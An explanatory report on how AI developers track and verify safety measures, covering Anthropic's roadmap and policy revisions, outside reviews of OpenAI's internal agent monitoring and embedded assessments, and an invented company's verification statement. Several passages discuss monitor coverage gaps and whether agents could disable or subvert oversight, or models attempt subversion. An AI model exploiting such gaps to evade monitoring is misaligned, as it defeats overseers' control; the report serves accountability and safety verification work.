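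Anthropic reported that it completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had run its automated system against three generations of classifiers, using the same eight questions it gave to bounty hunters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

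This is the best completion test of the four, because Anthropic named the point of comparison in advance and could not pick a weaker one later. But it did not define "more substantial" until it had to judge the results itself. The comparison also covered only biological weapons classifiers, although the goal mentioned chemical weapons.

The 24 results provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same eight questions appear three times. At 95 per cent confidence, 24 independent results would rule out a loss rate above about 12 per cent on similar questions, but eight would rule out only rates above 31 per cent.

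Anthropic's word "completed" is accurate because the goal was to establish a method. It doesn't show that Anthropic uses the method on each new classifier, as "implemented" would require. Finding a jailbreak protects nobody until staff fix the classifier, so a safety case would also need evidence of the fixes.

#### The secure-environment prototype

Anthropic wanted to learn how its research would work under extreme security. It planned to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with limited remote connections and matching physical security. Only the first phase had a deadline. By 15 May, Anthropic would list the components it needed and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

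On 5 May Anthropic moved the date from 15 May to 30 September, saying it had shifted the resources to a broader effort to strengthen its security. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. A federal plan would have kept 15 May in the completion column and shown the new date beside it. Anthropic's log and archive preserve the same information, but a reader who looks only at the current goal would miss it.

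In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had listed the necessary controls and built test environments to measure how much those controls would slow down its work. It had also built a prototype, which went further than the first phase required. But it had not focused on the physical controls, because it gave priority to other work.

The archive heading is "Completed September 30, 2026", which is stronger than "broadly achieved". Someone who read only the heading could assume the prototype included physical security. A more accurate entry would be "prototype, without physical controls".

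Anthropic also wrote that it had begun putting the listed controls into production, without saying which ones or where. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no target date, so readers cannot tell when the plan is late. The plan seems more optimistic than Anthropic's view in May, although isolating the systems that run models may be easier than isolating all of its research.

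#### Inference verification

The third goal was to build a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. This technique signs a model's output so that someone can trace it to a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could reveal that an attacker had secretly modified or replaced the model.

Anthropic built a prototype that checks output from its production systems. While doing so, it began signing all of its internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This was more than the goal required, and the word "prototype" understates the signing work. The label "implemented" applies only to internal traffic, since Anthropic did not claim the same coverage for customers.

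The signing has caught one rare and harmless error, which shows that it was operating but not how reliably it would detect an attacker.

Anthropic renamed "provable inference" to "inference verification" because there are several ways to gain high assurance about a model's output and the old name suggested a narrower approach. The explanation is reasonable, but the new name also no longer implies proof. A developer that renames a measure should say whether the completion test has changed and update the name everywhere. In the October roadmap, Anthropic still described its ambitious security projects as "currently focused on provable inference and a mock secure research environment".

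#### Upholding Claude's Constitution

The Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how Claude should behave. The fourth goal, due on 1 October 2026, was to keep this document current, check training data against it and assess whether the models follow it. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

Anthropic still assesses its models against the Constitution, and its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also plans to keep the public document up to date. A reader could wrongly take "retired" to mean that all this work had stopped.

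In July, Anthropic changed the deadline for those updates. The 90 days now run from the deployment of a model trained on the new version of the Constitution, rather than from "relevant internal updates". If Anthropic revised the Constitution on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 April, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 June. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new rule is easier for outsiders to check when the deployment is public, but it can give Anthropic more time.

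Anthropic did stop routinely using one measure, a separate review of a representative sample of training data, because the review found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat also found nothing. That is a sensible reason to stop a review, though Anthropic could first plant a few faulty examples in the data to confirm that the review would catch them.

Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did less of this than it had intended and did not say why or how much less. In February it had expressed moderate confidence in the interpretability part of the assessment work and high confidence in the rest, but the interpretability work appears to have gone better. One goal is not enough to judge Anthropic's forecasts, but developers should keep records of their forecasts and results so that readers can eventually judge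 how reliable the forecasts are.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to maintain the roadmap. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February. The three columns of its main table give the level of capability or use at which a risk becomes serious, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it believes the whole industry should do.

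The last two columns can differ greatly. For a model that could help an expert team develop a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers and access controls, to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal such a model. This would probably require security close to level 4 on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Williams and Freund describe that level in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

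A reader could mistake level 4 in Anthropic's policy for a planned measure. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, so a status table should include only those the company has separately decided to implement.

Anthropic's own plan for the threshold where AI can automate research consists largely of roadmap goals, such as automated red-teaming and systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes interpretability and adversarial testing among the requirements for those assessments. In October, Anthropic therefore retired a roadmap goal that overlaps with a plan in the policy. The policy requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals, so the next report should explain how the goal and the plan fit together.

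In February, Anthropic promised that its Risk Reports would describe the mitigations "we are implementing", which could include unfinished work. The July version also fixed this by changing the phrase to "we have implemented as of the coverage date", a date that can be no more than 30 days before publication. The list now excludes planned measures, and readers know the date on which it was accurate.

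### The dispute over revisable goals

Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sounded firmer, calling the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels.

Critics argue that goals a company can revise at any time do little to constrain it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough, and that the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release until the argument is strong enough. In his view, readers therefore have to trust the company.

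Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, raised a similar concern that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that commitment would have damaged its reputation. Their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy. The old commitment already had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar protections, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

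Anthropic's main reason for flexibility is competition. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It still commits to delaying development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument for safety, but only as long as it believes it still has that lead. In April it clarified that it could also pause in other circumstances.

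In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. First, it had struggled to tell when a model crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Second, it thought a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND described its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but believed this would defeat their purpose.

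Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

Rigid rules can also have bad effects. In a 2024 review of its first policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the extra time had improved their quality. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Williams and Freund describe a more serious problem with the old thresholds. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

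Anthropic hopes that the public goals in its roadmap will act as a "forcing function", meaning pressure that makes different teams finish difficult work together. Its best evidence is the stronger set of protections against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025. It had published "non-binding descriptions" of them seven months earlier, so a non-binding plan was carried out. However, the policy at the time required these protections once a model reached the relevant threshold, and missing a date in the roadmap has no such consequence. The example is therefore weaker evidence that the roadmap's goals will have the same effect.

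In the roadmap's first eight months, Anthropic finished automated red-teaming early, but it postponed the first phase of the secure environment by four and a half months and retired the Constitution goal 18 days after its target date. The published log at least let outsiders see these changes and, in most cases, the reasons for them.

A federal plan of action puts more pressure on a provider than Anthropic's roadmap puts on Anthropic, because FedRAMP will not certify a cloud service that has an open high risk. No outside official has that power over the roadmap, but Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that the company could make on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for each safety goal, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

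Wexcombe could do something similar by adding a consequence to its entry for network isolation: "If isolation has not passed its completion test by 31 March 2027, all high-risk workloads stop until it does." Only the board could move the date, but engineers could still change the design as they learned more.

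## Writing a verification statement

A verification statement records which claims a named party confirmed, which it found to be false, and which it did not check. At the end of March 2027, for example, someone has to tell Wexcombe's board whether network isolation passed its completion test. If the head of infrastructure reports the result, the board has only the word of the person responsible for the work. An outside reviewer may be more credible, but the board still needs to know what the reviewer checked.

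### What is there and what someone has checked

A reviewer might sort Wexcombe's measures into "existing", "absent" and "unverified". "Existing" and "absent" describe a measure, while "unverified" describes the reviewer's work. An unverified monitor is either running or not, and the reviewer doesn't know which. In a single column, the three words look like a scale on which "unverified" means partly implemented.

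The single column also loses information. Wexcombe says its monitor runs on coding jobs but not on customers' agents. If a reviewer checked neither claim, both entries would read "unverified", even though Wexcombe claims protection in the first case and admits it has none in the second. The statement should have one column for status and another for the reviewer's finding.

The findings column needs four values: confirmed, contradicted, inconclusive and not checked. "Inconclusive" means the reviewer looked and could not tell, perhaps because Wexcombe had deleted the logs. That is worth reporting separately from "not checked" because it reveals a problem with Wexcombe's records.

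Confirming that a measure is absent takes as much work as confirming that it exists. Suppose Wexcombe runs its evaluations on 40 machines, and a reviewer inspects 12 of them at random and finds no monitor. If the monitor were in fact running on four of the 40, the chance that the reviewer would miss all four is:

(28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.22, or 22 per cent

If it were running on eight of the 40 machines, the chance of missing it by inspecting 12 would still be 4 per cent. The reviewer can therefore write "absent from the 12 machines inspected" but not "absent from evaluation runs". Reading the settings of all 40 machines would justify the broader statement if the list of machines is complete.

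When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, and one answer can matter in a small sample.

### The parts of a statement

| Part | What to state | Too vague to use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, and the document and version it comes from | "Wexcombe's safeguards" |
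| Checker | The organisation and the people who did the work | "Independent experts" |
| Independence | Who paid, who chose the staff, and who could change or stop publication | "External" |
| Access | The systems, documents and people available, and any requests that the developer refused | "Deep access" |
| Method | Examination, interview or test, with the size of the sample | "Reviewed" |
| As-of date | The date or period that the finding describes | The publication date alone |
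| Result | A separate finding for each part of the claim | "Broadly satisfactory" |
| Not checked | Everything in the claim's scope that the checker left out, and why | Nothing |

The method entry should make clear whether the checker produced new evidence or assessed the developer's. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI gave it extra training to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Repeating this work would have been expensive, so OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The review lasted several weeks and led to changes in the procedure. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. A verification statement for this work could accurately say "outside assessors reviewed our method", but not "outside assessors tested the model".

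A checker can also rely on the developer's answers to questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI while evaluating GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers are useful because they commit the developer to specific facts, but they are still the developer's own claims. A statement should mark them as "attested", meaning that the developer formally vouched for them, and reserve "confirmed" for what the checker established itself.

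A verification statement should also include how much of the analysis the checker delegated to software. After the Hugging Face incident, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents because of the volume of material, and that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

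A developer that pays nothing for a review can still reduce its independence by choosing the reviewers or deciding whether to publish. Suppose a monitor has an even chance of being good, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of good monitors and 20 per cent of bad ones. After one favourable review, the probability that the monitor is good is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If the developer instead commissions three reviews and publishes just one of the favourable ones, the probability is only 67 per cent, assuming that the reviewers make independent errors. The published review would look the same in both cases, so the statement should give the number of reviews that the developer commissioned.

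A finding can also become misleading as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that this can happen within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply. For Wexcombe's monitor, one condition could be that the company has not changed the list of actions that trigger an alert.

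### Past facts and future claims

ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard for organisations that check other parties' claims, separates verification from validation. Verification checks whether a claim about past events or results already obtained is true, while validation checks whether a claim about an intended use or projected outcome is plausible.

A reviewer can use records to verify the claim "The monitor alerted staff to every unauthorised action in our September tests". In October 2026, a reviewer can only validate the claim "Network isolation will block every unapproved connection from April 2027", by examining the design, the budget and the assumptions behind the schedule. A favourable validation makes the plan more credible but leaves its status at "planned". Once the isolation is running, a reviewer has to verify it separately.

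AI developers use "verified" and "validated" loosely, and "validated" often means only "tested". A reader should therefore ask whether the claim describes something that has happened.

Some claims combine facts a reviewer can verify with predictions whose plausibility they can only judge. For example, a reviewer of OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack could verify when the newer monitors raised the alert, but could only judge whether staff would plausibly have then stopped the attack. A verification statement should report these two findings separately.

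### Levels of assurance

Accountants use standard wording to show how confident they are in a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "the company's statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that nothing came to their attention to make them think the statement was wrong. Readers can easily mistake this negative wording for approval, but a reviewer who spent only one afternoon on Wexcombe's monitor could truthfully write that nothing suggested it was off.

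Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for voluntary and legally required audits of the most advanced developers. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | Access, added to that of the level above in this table | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model through its interface, an overview of safety measures, written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
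| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Safety cases, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, the right to examine any system or decision, extensive continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

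For implementation status, the important boundary is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can confirm some measures directly, for example by sending requests to a model to see whether a customer-facing classifier blocks them. But the auditor would see a monitor on the company's own agents mainly through documents, and an AAL-1 audit cannot detect a gap between documents and practice. Wexcombe's internal monitor would therefore need an AAL-2 audit before anyone outside the company could confirm the label "implemented".

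Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year.

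The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. This is not a reason to reject it, but people who would not do the auditing should also review the cost estimates and recommended levels. The terms can also cause confusion. "Limited assurance" has an established meaning in accounting, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 engagements would not count as audits under some other standards. A statement should therefore include the name of the scheme that defines its level.

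### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain that the work concentrated on what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. In this report's terms, those are questions about coverage and effectiveness.

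The two reviewers had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, they had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

This engagement fits none of the four AALs neatly. It lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but the reviewers could read code and question engineers, which goes well beyond an AAL-1 auditor's usual access. When a review covers a single system, the reviewers' access may matter more than the review's length.

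Rein and Kaufman give the dates of the fieldwork and the date to which the findings apply, 21 July. The review left out the changes OpenAI was making during the exercise, so it could not show whether a gap was still open when the summary appeared in October.

A status table based on this review should list the weaknesses as confirmed to exist in July, and OpenAI's later fixes as the developer's claim, because the reviewers had not verified the fixes. It should also limit that claim to weaknesses "affecting its production safeguards", since OpenAI's assurance, as CNA reports it, covers only those. If a developer shortened this to "METR and Redwood found problems, which we have fixed", the reviewers' names would give the fixes undeserved credibility.

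OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

### Two versions of a review of Anthropic's report

METR published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The original covers the report as METR first received it. The updated version covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, though not necessarily in the same words. METR said it would publish a further update if the actual changes materially affected its opinions. Each version has an appendix describing the review process and how the two versions differ.

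METR recommends reading the original version of a report. This is a sensible default because developers can correct a report after seeing a reviewer's criticisms. A favourable review of the corrected text would show that the developer responded, but not how well it had argued its case without help. The updated version is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the current text is sound. Readers can't tell which version METR assessed if the citation is only "METR reviewed the February report".

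METR judged the conclusion separately from the evidence. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR changed its assessment because of what it learned after the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

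The lack of reports is a failure to find something, but it is some evidence here because many people were using the model and such an achievement would probably have attracted attention. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for the review, and METR also used non-public material from an earlier review. Readers of the public report therefore cannot reproduce every step of METR's reasoning, but they can learn from the appendix on process what kind of material they are missing.

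### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI connected the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

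| Assessor | Subject | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
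| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

These assessments will provide little direct evidence about implementation status. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's second assessment, a repeat review of OpenAI's monitoring, would come closest, but at the time of the announcement OpenAI had only "preliminarily agreed" to it, so its scope was not settled.

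The difference between past and future also applies to the four claims that Apollo will assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A search of OpenAI's records can confirm this only for the activity that OpenAI recorded. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". Apollo can test this on examples, but applying the results to future models would be validation.

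#### The terms of access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of the assessment in enough detail that most of a verification statement could be written before the work begins. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can see at least one internal-only model, selected alignment tests, many records of earlier runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask OpenAI for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish a list of its requests, OpenAI's answers and the effect of any refusals on its conclusions.

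The list of requests is particularly useful. If Transluce asked for a monitor's logs and OpenAI refused, readers would know that the logs were marked "not checked" because of OpenAI's decision. Without the list, they might think Transluce had considered the logs unimportant.

Apollo's agreement restricts what its staff can learn from conversations. The assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's pre-approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

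Suppose that, under the same rule, an engineer at Wexcombe told a reviewer that the monitor had been down for nine days in July. The reviewer could publish this if they found the gap in the logs or if Wexcombe attested to it. Otherwise, the reviewer could write only that Wexcombe had declined to attest to information from an employee. The rule protects Wexcombe from rumours and honest mistakes, but it gives the company the most control over facts that left no record.

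Critics said the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators, and that the three objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

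OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Thezvi, despite his criticism, welcomed the pilots as credible work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. The agreements improve on reviews of documents alone, but "employee-like access" is an inaccurate description of them.

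### Confidentiality and checking

A developer has legitimate reasons to keep some findings private. A full account of a monitor's blind spots would help anyone trying to evade it. CNA reported that companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. But a reader cannot judge a finding without seeing the evidence for it, and a developer that decides what counts as confidential could remove whatever embarrasses it.

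Apollo's terms partly address the second problem. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Reviewers have had this right to varying degrees in recent reviews.

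| Review | What the reviewers could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Apart from those noted in the report, no redactions were important to the conclusions |
| The Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | The same, for OpenAI's redactions |
| The review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | That OpenAI had the right to redact, but not independently what it redacted |
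| Apollo's pilot, terms of November 2026 | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce's pilot, terms of November 2026 | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR puts the sentence about redactions near the top of its risk report, directly after the assessment period. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) opens with almost the same sentence. It tells readers whether the redacted material would change their view, without revealing the developer's secrets. Readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what was important.

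The verifier can also give the complete report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The agreement forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, so the committee can read findings that the public will not see. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

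When Wexcombe redacts information, it could remove details of how a measure works before removing whether, where and when it operates. It can keep the list of phrases that trigger its monitor secret, because readers lose little without it. The coverage figure is harder to handle. The board needs to know that the monitor covers 240 of 400 high-risk workloads, but a dishonest employee who read that evaluation runs have no monitor would know where to work. Wexcombe could give the board the exact figure at once and publish "less than two thirds" until it closes the gap. It should not publish only the 95 per cent figure for all workloads, because that would hide the gap and readers would not know that anything was missing.

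### A complete statement for Wexcombe

Suppose Wexcombe hires Larkmoor, an invented review firm, to check the sentence about three protections in its report on W-2. Larkmoor gives the board this statement:

| Part | Larkmoor's statement, 30 October 2026 (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Claim | "We protect W-2 with refusal training, a monitor for unauthorised actions, and network isolation." From Wexcombe's report on W-2, version of 1 October 2026. |
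| Checker | Ines Varga and Tom Okell, engineers at Larkmoor. |
| Independence | Wexcombe paid a fixed fee and approved both engineers after a security check. It could correct factual errors and request redactions, but could not stop publication. Neither engineer has worked for Wexcombe. Wexcombe says that it commissioned no other review of this claim. |
| Access | Training records, network settings, job records for all 10,000 internal workloads on 1 October, and alert logs for September. Larkmoor chose the six employees it interviewed. Wexcombe refused a request for access to customers' agents. |
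| Method | Verification by examination, interview and live test. The tests ran from 12 to 16 October, without warning to the staff on duty. |
| Assurance | In the accountants' sense: limited for refusal training, reasonable for the other confirmed or contradicted claims. |
| As-of date | 1 October 2026. The live tests describe only the days on which they took place. |
| Not checked | Customers' agents; the monitor's operation before September; whether refusal training withstands skilled attackers; whether staff can stop an agent in time after an alert; whether the March 2027 date for network isolation is realistic. |
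| Later changes | Wexcombe says that on 20 October it corrected the address to which two test alerts went astray. Larkmoor has not verified this. |
| Redactions | The public version omits the wording of the test actions and gives high-risk coverage as "less than two thirds". Wexcombe requested no other redactions. The board has the full version. |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or earlier if Wexcombe replaces W-2, changes the monitor or moves agents to other machines. |

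Larkmoor's results for each part of the claim are:

| Measure and scope | Status on 1 October | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, all versions of W-2 | Implemented | Confirmed with limited assurance. Nothing in the training records or in 200 test requests suggested that any version lacked it. |
| Monitor, 9,500 internal coding jobs | Operating | Confirmed. Job records show the monitor on every job, including 240 high-risk ones. In 30 live tests it detected every forbidden action, and 28 alerts reached the person on duty. |
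| Monitor, 500 internal evaluation runs | Absent | Claim contradicted. Job records show no monitor on any of these runs, of which 160 were high-risk. |
| Monitor, customers' agents | Absent, according to Wexcombe | Not checked. |
| Network isolation, all internal workloads | Planned | Claim contradicted. The network settings contain no such restriction, and test agents reached an unapproved address from every type of workload. |
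| Network isolation, customers' agents | Planned, according to Wexcombe | Not checked. |

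## Recognising evidence inflation

Wexcombe had a monitor, good test results and a design for network isolation, but Larkmoor contradicted parts of Wexcombe's claim about three protections. Wexcombe's fault was evidence inflation, which means presenting evidence as if it supported more than it does. The phrase is not an established technical term.

Safety engineers call a problem similar to evidence inflation the "Approximation to the Truth". Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, listed it among seven traps for people who write safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, summarises the traps in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. In this trap, the writer ignores real complications to make a safety case look coherent. For example, a writer may claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cite the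 hazard log as evidence, when the real argument is less straightforward.

A document can inflate evidence even if every sentence in it is literally true and the writer believes the impression it gives. The effect on a decision is the same as if the writer had lied. Wexcombe's estimate of successful attempts was 26 times too low when it counted an unbuilt measure and a partial one as complete.

### Seven forms of inflation

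| Form | Inflated sentence (invented examples) | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in the present tense | "Network isolation stops W-2's agents from reaching unapproved addresses." | "We plan to finish network isolation in March 2027. Until then, W-2's agents can reach any address." |
| A prototype's result applied to deployment | "Our classifier catches 94 per cent of harmful requests." | "Our prototype flagged 47 of 50 harmful requests in stored transcripts. It does not yet run on customers' requests." |
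| Missing coverage | "Our monitor detected all 60 unauthorised actions in tests." | "Our monitor detected all 60 unauthorised actions in tests on coding agents. It does not run on evaluation runs or customers' agents." |
| A policy as proof of practice | "Staff run agents only on monitored machines." | "Our rules require staff to run agents only on monitored machines. In a check of 50 runs, 46 followed the rule." |
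| Old evidence for a changed system | "Skilled attackers found no way past our monitor." | "Skilled attackers found no way past our monitor in April, when it ran on W-1. Nobody has repeated the exercise on W-2." |
| One result counted several times | "Our tests, our risk report and an outside review all show that the monitor is reliable." | "Our tests suggest that the monitor is reliable. The risk report cites those tests, and the outside reviewer read the results but ran no new tests." |
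| Completion by redefining the goal | "We completed the isolation project on time." | "We isolated all high-risk coding jobs on time. Our original goal also included evaluation runs, which we dropped in February." |

People often describe a plan in the present tense by accident. Engineers use that tense in specifications, where "the filter blocks unlisted addresses" describes how the filter should behave. If a colleague copies the sentence into a safety report while the filter is still only planned, it becomes a false claim that the filter already works this way. A reader can check by asking when the measure first operated.

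A prototype's test results may not hold in deployment, even if the software is unchanged. Suppose Wexcombe tested its classifier on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and the classifier flagged 47 of the harmful ones (94 per cent) and 5 of the harmless ones (10 per cent). If customers send 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, the same rates would produce 94 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. Wexcombe would probably have to make the classifier less sensitive before anyone could use it, and the 94 per cent figure would no longer apply.

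Editing tends to remove the words that state coverage. The phrase "on coding agents" looks like a detail, so someone shortening a page to a paragraph will cut it early. The original document may still state the limit, so a reader should check it whenever a summary gives a result without its scope.

Policies are weak evidence because people don't always follow them. Similarly, *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides on how to judge arguments, gives minimal credibility to "process arguments", such as claims that engineers built a system to a certain standard or that quality staff reviewed its requirements. According to the slides, these arguments are acceptable for consumers but not for producers, presumably because producers can inspect their own product, while consumers often have nothing better to go on.

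Old evidence is most persuasive when the record is long. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, lets engineers justify using existing software for a new purpose because it is "proven in use". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion among system-safety specialists, called the standard's requirements for this justification weak. Wexcombe's monitor might have run on W-1 for two years without missing anything, but if W-2 can write a program that carries out a forbidden action an hour later, the monitor's record doesn't cover that method.

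Counting a result more than once makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wexcombe's 60 successful tests put the upper limit on the monitor's failure rate at 4.9 per cent. A reader who mistook three reports of this result for three separate sets of tests would calculate the limit from 180 tests and get about 1.7 per cent. To avoid this, the reader has to trace each citation back to the date and place of the test.

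A developer may have good reasons for changing a goal, such as finding the first version impractical. But it inflates the evidence if it then reports completion without mentioning the change. A reader can detect this by comparing the current wording with the first published version, if the developer has kept that version available.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, finished refuelling in the air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received two warnings, one of them for fire. Six minutes after the fire warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to.

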